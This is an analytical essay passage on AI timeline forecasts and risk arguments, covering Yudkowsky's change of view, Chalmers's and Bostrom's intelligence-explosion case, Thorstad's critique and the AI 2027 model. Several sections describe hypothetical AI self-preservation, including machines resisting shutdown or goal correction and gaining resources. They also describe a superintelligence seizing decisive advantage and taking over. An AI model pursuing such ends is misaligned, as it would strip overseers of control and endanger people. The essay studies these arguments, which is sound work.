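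Human-level AI may not arrive earlier than forecast, even if AI beats every forecast on benchmarks. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to score, and developers can train their models on similar tasks. AI could still be slow to learn the parts of a job that nobody knows how to score. Progress can be uneven even on narrow skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models suddenly improved at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

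The forecast dates are unreliable, and for human-level AI the direction of the error is unknown. People who publish bold predictions have usually been too early, while recent panels have usually been too late about events that can already be checked. Kurzweil belongs to the first group, so his record isn't a reason to move survey dates later when the researchers surveyed have recently underestimated the speed of progress.

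When the direction of an error is unknown, it is sensible to widen the range of dates. Armstrong also advised people to "spread those error bars" in a talk on the 2012 study, and his advice doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. A wider range makes 2029 a poor date to plan around, but it also makes human-level AI in the next ten years harder to rule out.

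## The Singularity Institute's change from promoting superintelligence to warning against it

The skeptics' argument depends on a record of wrong predicted dates and on its first premise, that warnings of AI risk rest on singularity forecasts. The best historical evidence for that premise is Yudkowsky's career. In 1996, aged 17, he wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligent machine, but the institute, since renamed, now calls for a worldwide ban on building one.

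### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky's first argument came out of a quarrel on the Extropians' email list in November 1996. He had written that smarter beings would invent still smarter ones until "everything goes to infinity". Robin Hanson, later an economics professor, objected that this depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If it gets harder fast enough, smarter beings will take longer over each improvement than their predecessors did. Yudkowsky (1996) replied with a short derivation:

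1. Computing power doubles every two years.
2. Those are two years of researchers' work, so it really doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them.
3. Once the researchers are AIs, doubling the computing power makes them think twice as fast, and the next two subjective years take one calendar year.
4. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on.

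The doubling times add up to a finite number:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computing power would therefore become infinite four years after AI researchers matched human ones. At each doubling, it would have reached 4/(4 − t) times its starting level, where t is the number of years elapsed. That is a factor of 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. At four years the formula divides by zero, so the curve has a mathematical singularity, unlike Kurzweil's exponential, which stays finite in every year.

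The result depends on assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes r times as much work as the one before, the total is 4/(2 − r) years, provided r is below 2. The four years become eight if r is 1.5 and forty if r is 1.9. If r is 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and each doubling takes two years forever, as it did when people did the research.

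Yudkowsky thought his argument avoided Hanson's objection because it only required researchers to become faster, not smarter. But chips can also become harder to improve, and thinking faster doesn't get a factory built faster. If every doubling takes six months of building and testing, computing power can't double more than twice a year, so its growth is no faster than exponential.

Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, disputed even the first step. Leitl (1996) thought computing was already "in the saturation zone", and complained that memory speeds were hardly rising and that his old home computer had started up in about a second. He was wrong about saturation, since hardware kept improving for decades. He also objected, correctly, that a mathematical singularity is not the same as the technological one.

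To get a date, Yudkowsky needed to know when computers would match the brain. Later that month, in *Nanotechnology*, an email to a stranger who had praised the technology in Fortune magazine, Yudkowsky (1996) estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and computers of the time 10¹². Closing that gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, so at 18 months each, computers would match the brain in about 2021. The shorter doubling time also reduces the sum of the infinite series from four years to three, so he arrived at "approximately 2025".

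Yudkowsky also gave other dates. The blogger Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted the opening of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", which contains the same series of doublings and the year 2021. Yudkowsky added that he would like to reach the singularity sooner. In January 2000, he announced a plan to build the AI himself, with a target of 2010. All three years have passed without a singularity.

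He had little trust in the derivation even in 1996. In the email where he gave the 2025 date, he called his arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because bacteria doubling in a dish don't outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

### A movement and an institute

When Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the list, he included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Just over three years later, he turned this goal into a creed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". An earlier definition had required only a belief that progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky's definition excluded people who only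 believed, and anyone who hoped to become superhuman alone and leave everyone else behind.

He wanted superintelligence built quickly, partly because he thought it would improve humanity's chances of survival. He believed that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. The superweapon he feared most was nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short war across the whole planet. He thought a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He also opposed waiting because 150,000 people died every day and all four of his grandparents were still alive.

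He opposed banning any of these technologies, including nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the western democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would soon lead to laws against the others.

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published at the start of 2000, proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own code, and finish it before anyone had working nanotechnology. That July, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two fellow enthusiasts. Much of the plan soon became obsolete.

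### How the expected good outcome disappeared

Yudkowsky later wrote a series of autobiographical posts about his mistakes. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls someone asking in the 1990s how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. It seemed obvious to him then that it would be supermoral, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and because nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

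The chimpanzee example shows that understanding some ethical ideas requires intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough to make someone behave ethically. A clever fraudster, for instance, understands honesty without practising it.

In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, Eliezer Yudkowsky first saw that humanity could die out. When others on his side said that unbreakable diamond walls would make defence easy, he pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that this should have made him rethink everything. Instead he decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he had already planned.

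In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, but he was no longer sure this would prevent them from taking people apart for their atoms. He accepted that possibility, asking whether it was so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the singularity would be much the same whether the probabilities in question were 0 or 90 percent.

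Yudkowsky could be this calm because of an argument he later disowned. He reasoned that if there is a true morality, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it, so whatever it does will be right, and if there isn't, nothing matters, so nothing is lost. But a machine could discover what is right without having the goal of doing it, and people's lives matter to them even if there is no true morality. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he blames the error on "a mysterious view of morality".

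By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that a superintelligence would be moral. That year, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether the machine would be "helpful or hostile" and proposed a design meant to make it benevolent. He still thought he could solve the problem. Late in 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997, worked out what it would have done, and was appalled. Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the change in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025): Yudkowsky set out to build superintelligence in 2000, realized in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and realized in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard.

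Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want, but he still believed that one was coming and would transform everything. A skeptic can fairly say that he never had to make a new case for those beliefs. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the change, though, because he gave up the conclusion he most wanted to be true. His memoirs show that he had been just as certain of the opposite view, which is a reason to be wary of his certainty.

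### The Summits and the new name

In its early years the Institute was tiny, and Kurzweil was the most famous person associated with the singularity. In 2006 the Institute helped organize the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, where Kurzweil gave the main talk. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also spoke, along with doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The Summits continued until 2012, and Kurzweil sat on the Institute's board for part of that time.

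Yudkowsky and Kurzweil shared a stage but held different theories of the singularity. Yudkowsky's complaint that people mix up three schools of singularity began as a talk at the 2007 Summit, where most of the audience had come for Kurzweil. The confusion persisted. The journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later wrote, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the interview had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

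In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training organization that Kurzweil had co-founded. The next month the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The new name ended constant confusion between the two organizations and dropped the word "Singularity", which most people associated with Kurzweil's predicted dates.

The institute kept the theory behind its old name. One of the first books it published under the new name was *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about that on the Extropians' list 17 years earlier, and neither had persuaded the other.

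### What the 2025 book kept and dropped

In their book, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

| Question | Yudkowsky, 1996–2000 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI rapidly improve AI? | Yes | Yes |
| What is at stake? | Humanity's whole future | The same |
| What happens by default? | A good outcome, at first with certainty | Human extinction |
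| When? | 2010, 2021 or 2025 | No date |
| What should people do? | Build it as soon as possible | Ban it everywhere |

Yudkowsky also reversed his position on bans. In 2000 he called suppressing the development of a dangerous technology "suicide". According to a profile in DT Next, he has since said that countries should be prepared to bomb data centres if a rogue nation threatens to build superhuman AI in breach of an international agreement. He used to agree with Vinge that a ban would only hand the technology to someone else. He now thinks that if superintelligence kills whoever builds it, every government, including rival ones, has a reason to enforce a ban. This argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence is that dangerous.

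The book's title is a conditional claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately give no date. They think it is easy to predict that someone will eventually build superintelligence if nobody prevents it, but hard to predict when. Yudkowsky had by then rejected the method behind his own 1996 dates. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", stages a debate with a character based on Moravec, who extrapolates computing power to 2010 and compares it with the brain's. Yudkowsky answers that AI programs and brains use computing power so differently that matching the totals is little help in predicting when AI will arrive.

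Yudkowsky has mostly avoided giving dates, but in 2017 he bet Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect score in the review of futurists, that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives until then.

Without the idea that intelligence brings goodness, superintelligence could turn out well or badly, so the book's prediction of extinction needs a further argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. In their view, few of those goals would leave room for people if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit. The prediction depends mostly on this last claim, which a reader can dispute without having any view about Moore's law.

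Critics who group AI warnings with transhumanism and related movements under the label TESCREAL emphasize this lineage. MIRI and the people it influenced, including many who now work at AI companies, do share this origin, but others reached the same worry from different starting points.

### Wiener, Russell and Hinton

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published his warning in the journal Science in 1960. He had been struck by a checkers program that learned to beat the man who wrote it. He warned that a machine that learns can choose moves its makers didn't foresee, and can act so fast that they notice too late to stop it. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

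Wiener compared such machines to the magic charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to plan a country's wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules don't match what the country's people care about, the machine might win on points with a plan that destroys the country. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or accelerating technological progress, and Wiener died in 1964, before there was a singularity movement.

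Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, objects to how the field defines success. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the usual approach as giving a machine a fixed objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. Russell argues that nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a more capable machine will sacrifice what is missing more thoroughly. The machine will also tend to resist being switched off, because a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and have to learn it from how people behave.

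Russell's diagnosis is less independent than Wiener's because he takes Good's intelligence explosion seriously and had read Bostrom by the time he wrote his book. But the diagnosis comes from the mathematics of his own field, and it applies to any sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective, however slowly people develop such a machine.

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks and worried little about losing control of them, because he thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely. He had come to think that digital minds might have an advantage over biological ones. Thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn something different and share it by copying the strengths of their connections, while people must pass on what they know through speech and writing, which are slower. He was also impressed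 that language models held far more facts than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

Dates matter more to Hinton than to the other two, because much of his alarm came from shortening his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. He based the new estimate on the behaviour of systems his own field had built, which he had not predicted from any price curve. It could still be wrong, since knowing many facts and sharing them quickly isn't the same as being able to outwit people. If the estimate is wrong, the danger will come later than he fears, but digital copies will still be able to share what they learn.

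## Bostrom's risk argument and its dependence on an intelligence explosion

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the best-known argument for AI risk. The argument doesn't rely on Kurzweil's curves, but it does use an intelligence explosion, mainly to explain how a single AI system could overpower everyone else. In 2010, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers had turned Good's paragraph about such an explosion into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers took up the subject after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

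### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters there will soon be AI+.
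3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will soon be AI++.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed shortages of energy or money, disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of interest in building the machines, and active prevention. He thought the most likely defeater was people or machines choosing not to go ahead. The machines might refuse because a more intelligent successor would not be in their interest. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about prevention, they agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993.

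The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the hard part was finding the right software. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

In support of premise 1, he argues that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Bostrom points out a weakness in this kind of reasoning. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if that happens on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where life begins. We can therefore infer little from its evolution here about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

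Premise 2 relies on the fact that engineers can usually improve a program once it works. Chalmers makes an exception for brain emulation, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy smarter.

Premise 3 depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, as in Walsh's version of the loop, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

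Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without designing any computers, so a more intelligent person isn't always a better designer. Both objections seem right, though they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted. Chalmers himself thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

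### Why Bostrom avoids the word "singularity"

Bostrom complains that people have used "singularity" confusedly in many senses and that the word has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian)" aura. He keeps only one part of the idea, the intelligence explosion.

Bostrom's first chapter includes the kind of evidence Kurzweil favors. Robin Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks. But Bostrom says he places little weight on the pattern, and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously doesn't depend on curve-fitting.

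He also estimated that repeating the evolution of intelligence inside a computer in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3 × 10¹⁶, and even a century of Moore's law would not close that gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but he couldn't say whether this would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so he didn't use the calculation to predict a date. Kurzweil faced a similar uncertainty about the brain but chose a single figure and went ahead with his forecast.

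The preface says that the argument does not depend on AI being close. Bostrom thought it "somewhat likely" to arrive this century.

### From goals to world domination

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) restates Bostrom's case as a series of propositions to criticize it. Two concern the goals a superintelligent machine would have, and the others concern how it would become able to achieve them.

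The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This contradicts the young Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence brings goodness. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that engineers are likely to build a machine with a harmful goal.

Much of the danger in Bostrom's argument comes from the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things will usually help a machine achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. How strongly the thesis applies depends on the goal. A machine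 designed to finish one small job by noon has much less use for extra resources than one designed to make as many paperclips as possible.

To threaten humanity, such a machine also needs power. Bostrom argues that one system could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a technological lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". This part of his argument depends on an intelligence explosion. If the leading project goes from human level to superintelligence in a week and its nearest rival is three months behind, the leader will have superintelligence before the rival reaches human level. If the same climb takes ten years, a three-month lead gives little advantage. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, and he thought it likely that the takeoff would be one or the other.

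The speed of takeoff is also why Bostrom thinks people will get only one chance to give a superintelligence the right goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop them from replacing it or changing those goals.

### The takeoff equation

Bostrom's model of takeoff has two quantities. *Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is difficulty, or how much effort each unit of improvement takes. With I for intelligence, O for effort and R for difficulty, the rate of improvement is:

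dI/dt = O/R

At first all the effort comes from people. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, explains that the machine eventually reaches a "crossover" after which it does most of the work on itself. From then on, effort grows with intelligence, I. If effort is proportional to I, how intelligence grows depends entirely on how difficulty changes.

If difficulty stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, so intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty falls as 1/I, dividing by it adds another factor of I, so dI/dt is proportional to I² and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. If difficulty rises as I², dI/dt is proportional to 1/I, and progress keeps slowing. The three cases can be compared by starting each at I = 1 and letting the first doubling take a year.

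| Difficulty | I after t years | Time to grow 1,024-fold | What happens to a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 1/(1 − t/2) | Just under 2 years | It grows without limit |
| Constant | 2ᵗ | 10 years | The leader stays 19 percent ahead |
| Rises as I² | √(1 + 3t) | About 350,000 years | It shrinks toward nothing |

All three machines improve themselves, and each puts in more effort as it becomes more intelligent. An observer would have trouble telling them apart during the first year. If difficulty falls, the rival has reached only about 8 times its starting level when the leader has reached 200 times. In the bottom row, the rival nearly catches up. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough to turn a short lead into a decisive advantage, since even exponential growth doesn't widen the leader's relative advantage.

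Benthall works out the case where difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. The extra difficulty then cancels the extra effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. On the table's scale, intelligence would take 1,023 years to grow 1,024-fold.

Bostrom illustrates an explosion with the 1/I case, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in about 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures assume that the human developers keep contributing. If the machine worked alone, the first doubling would take nine months. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the result means only that growth would continue until something outside the model stopped it.

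Bostrom suggests that difficulty could fall or stay low because plenty of hardware may already be available when the right software arrives, and because a machine able to read could quickly absorb a whole library. A reader in *Superintelligence 6* replied that each of these can happen only once and that both had probably happened already. The point about reading looks even stronger now, because developers have trained language models on enormous amounts of text and no intelligence explosion has followed.

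### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence, after reaching human level, would grow fast enough for long enough to leave humans far behind. He doesn't dispute that it might reach human level.

One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones for any machines that replace them.

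Readers debated this under a summary of the paper by Riley Harris. One pointed out that standard models of economic growth can produce an explosion even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most jobs and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. The reason is easy to see in a simple version. Let L be the number of AI workers, A the output of each, and s the share of output spent on making more of them:

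dL/dt = sAL

The workforce then grows at the rate sA. If its research raises A, however slowly, that rate keeps rising. A defender of the paper answered that it was about intelligence, not the economy. That is a fair description, but the model's feedback also applies to research. A better answer is that the model works only if energy, factories and everything else keep up with the workforce.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is that if a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Benthall makes a related argument about prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A machine can improve its predictions by rewriting its own code only until its calculations are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. After that, it needs better hardware or better data, which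 it has to collect. This rules out an intelligence explosion in a machine that can't get hardware or data from outside. It doesn't establish how far today's machines are from those limits, or how quickly a machine with money and an internet connection could obtain both.

Other readers of Harris's summary thought that developers would work around most bottlenecks. If developers ran short of data, they could use extra computing power to generate more, or write programs that need less. One reader added that bottlenecks had not stopped machines from becoming vastly better than people at chess. But a chess program can practise against itself millions of times without waiting for a factory or a laboratory, and much of the work of improving AI cannot be done that way.

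Thorstad's most direct objection is to the assumption that difficulty falls as 1/I. Bostrom had supposed that the capacity of computer systems doubled about every 18 months while people's effort stayed roughly constant. Each year's gain would then grow in proportion to capacity with no added effort, so the effort per unit of gain would fall as 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

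This correction alone weakens the argument less than he suggests. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The equation uses fixed units, and although the next doubling had become 18 times harder by 2014, adding a fixed number of transistors had become about 165,000 times easier. Difficulty would still fall roughly as 1/I^0.8, and if effort kept pace with I, the formula would still reach infinity in finite time.

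But transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly steady gains in performance. If intelligence grows like a chess rating, each new point has been harder to gain than the last.

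So whether difficulty rises or falls depends partly on the unit. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. Thorstad said that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that consistently grew exponentially. METR's measure of the length of task that AI systems can complete is now a candidate, though hours of human work aren't a unit of intelligence. It may be better to avoid choosing a unit and ask how much more AI research gets done each time the machines doing it improve.

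Thorstad and Bostrom also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad calls an explosion an extraordinary claim that deserves very low credence until someone produces extraordinary evidence. Bostrom admits that many points in his book are "probably wrong" but thinks the usual alternative, that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now, is worse supported. Both can be partly right, since the evidence doesn't justify confidence in an explosion, but too little is known about how the difficulty of further improvement changes to be nearly certain that one won't happen.

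### Did singularity beliefs enter through the surveys?

Fisher and Severini argue that Bostrom reintroduced singularity thinking by taking his dates from surveys of AI researchers. The surveys, which he co-ran, asked when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answer was 2040.

If the charge is right, the groups closest to the singularity movement should give the earliest dates. To some extent they did. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 2040, and people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048, but members of the Greek AI association and respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers gave 2050. Leaving out the two conference groups would move the date by about ten years but keep it in the middle of the century. Respondents to AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey gave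 a similar date for a stricter milestone.

Singularity thinking could still have influenced all these researchers. But Fisher and Severini's claim that such thinking was pervasive in the field is hard to reconcile with a remark they quote from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism.

They also make Bostrom's conclusion sound firmer than it was. They say human-level AI is likely by mid-century, if not considerably sooner. Bostrom wrote that it had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by then and some chance of arriving "considerably sooner or much later". He warned that the survey samples were small and possibly unrepresentative, and he thought the respondents had given too little probability to late dates.

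The surveys also can't be the source of Bostrom's belief in a fast takeoff, because he considered a quick transition more likely than the respondents did. They gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI, and the most cited researchers gave 5 percent. If Bostrom inherited a belief from the singularity tradition, it was Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which he argues for openly in its own chapter.

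### What survives without an explosion

Thorstad concludes that without an intelligence explosion, Bostrom's argument loses its original reason for treating AI with the wrong goals as a threat to humanity's existence. This conclusion holds for some of the argument's steps.

| Step in the argument | If there is no explosion |
|---|---|
| Machines can eventually surpass people | Survives, though it may take much longer |
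| A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal | Survives |
| Many goals favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Survives |
| One system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else | Loses its main support |
| People get only one chance to set the goals correctly | Loses its main support |
| The default outcome is catastrophe | Needs another account of how machines gain power |

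With a slow takeoff, people could see weaker systems misbehave and correct the problem before building stronger ones. Rival companies and governments would have machines nearly as capable as the leader's. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, expect something like this. They distinguish intelligence from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. Human intelligence has barely changed over recorded history, but techne has improved enormously and varies more from person to person. They infer that machines would overtake people in techne gradually, and that human organizations could therefore keep control of them.

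Gradual change gives people time, but they still have to use it well. A machine that reaches superintelligence after fifty years is as capable as one that gets there in a week, and it has the same reasons to resist shutdown. Chalmers adds that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. Anyone who expects catastrophe after a slow takeoff has to explain how machines would gain so much power while people were watching. One possible explanation is that people kept handing it over.

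## AI 2027: a recent forecast of runaway AI progress

Bostrom did not say when an intelligence explosion would happen. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes one month by month and sets it in 2027. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland leads the all-time ranking of a forecasting contest at RAND, an American research institute. In their story, an invented company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research. The systems take over coding, speed up the work on their own successors and become superintelligent within the year. The story has two endings that depend on what the government does, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

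The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI, though many readers took it for a confident prediction. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave AGI even odds, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to come later. The story's details are less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AI perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

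### From task lengths to a date

The forecast starts from a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, because longer tasks are harder to do reliably. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

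The simpler of the two timeline models behind *AI 2027* turns this trend into a date in four steps:

1. Start from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with a first doubling in 4.5 months.
2. Give about 40 percent probability to steady doubling, and about as much to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.
3. Choose the horizon at which AI becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland chose ten years. His fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
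4. Bring the date forward to allow for AI's help with the research.

For step 4, the model multiplies the speed of software progress by a number that starts at about 1.1 and rises as AI improves. At 1.1, a day of work brings as much progress as 1.1 days at the 2024 rate. The model then averages this multiplier with a multiplier of 1 for computing power, on the assumption that AI doesn't speed up growth in computing power. If AI made software research five times as fast, overall progress would be three times as fast.

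Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 has similar steps.

| | Kurzweil | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Computing power that $1,000 buys | Length of the software tasks that AI can complete |
| Record behind it | About a century, 49 machines | About six years, 11 AI models |
| Growth | The doubling time keeps shrinking | In the superexponential case, the same |
| Threshold | A billion times the computing power of all human brains | Tasks of 1.5 months or 10 years |
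| Step to intelligence | Researchers learn the brain's methods | AI that can do long test tasks can do a researcher's job |
| Feedback | Part of the hardware trend | A separate multiplier on research speed |

METR's measure is a better starting point than Kurzweil's because it tracks what AI systems can do rather than the price of hardware. But Kurzweil's record is far longer, and *AI 2027* still has to extrapolate from test tasks to real research. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try.

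Unlike the doubling time of computing power, the doubling time of time horizons has shrunk at least once. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates in January 2026 using more tasks. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which means tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This acceleration could be a single change to a faster but steady pace, whereas the superexponential curve requires the pace to keep rising.

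### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough criticism of the timelines model came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out where the superexponential curve leads. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

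AI would therefore be able to do tasks of any length before the end of the decade. Yudkowsky's 1996 series reached infinity in the same way.

The limit of 45 months doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035.

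The threshold makes little difference either. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half. With steady doubling, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. On the superexponential curve, it would take 29 and 37 months, even before adding AI's help with research. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and titotal found little reason to choose the superexponential one. Two different curves fitted METR's 11 data points equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

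The research multiplier was also inconsistent with Jurkovic's own estimate that AI had sped up research by 3 to 30 percent since 2022. Extended back to that year, the multiplier falls to about 0.6, which implies a far larger speedup.

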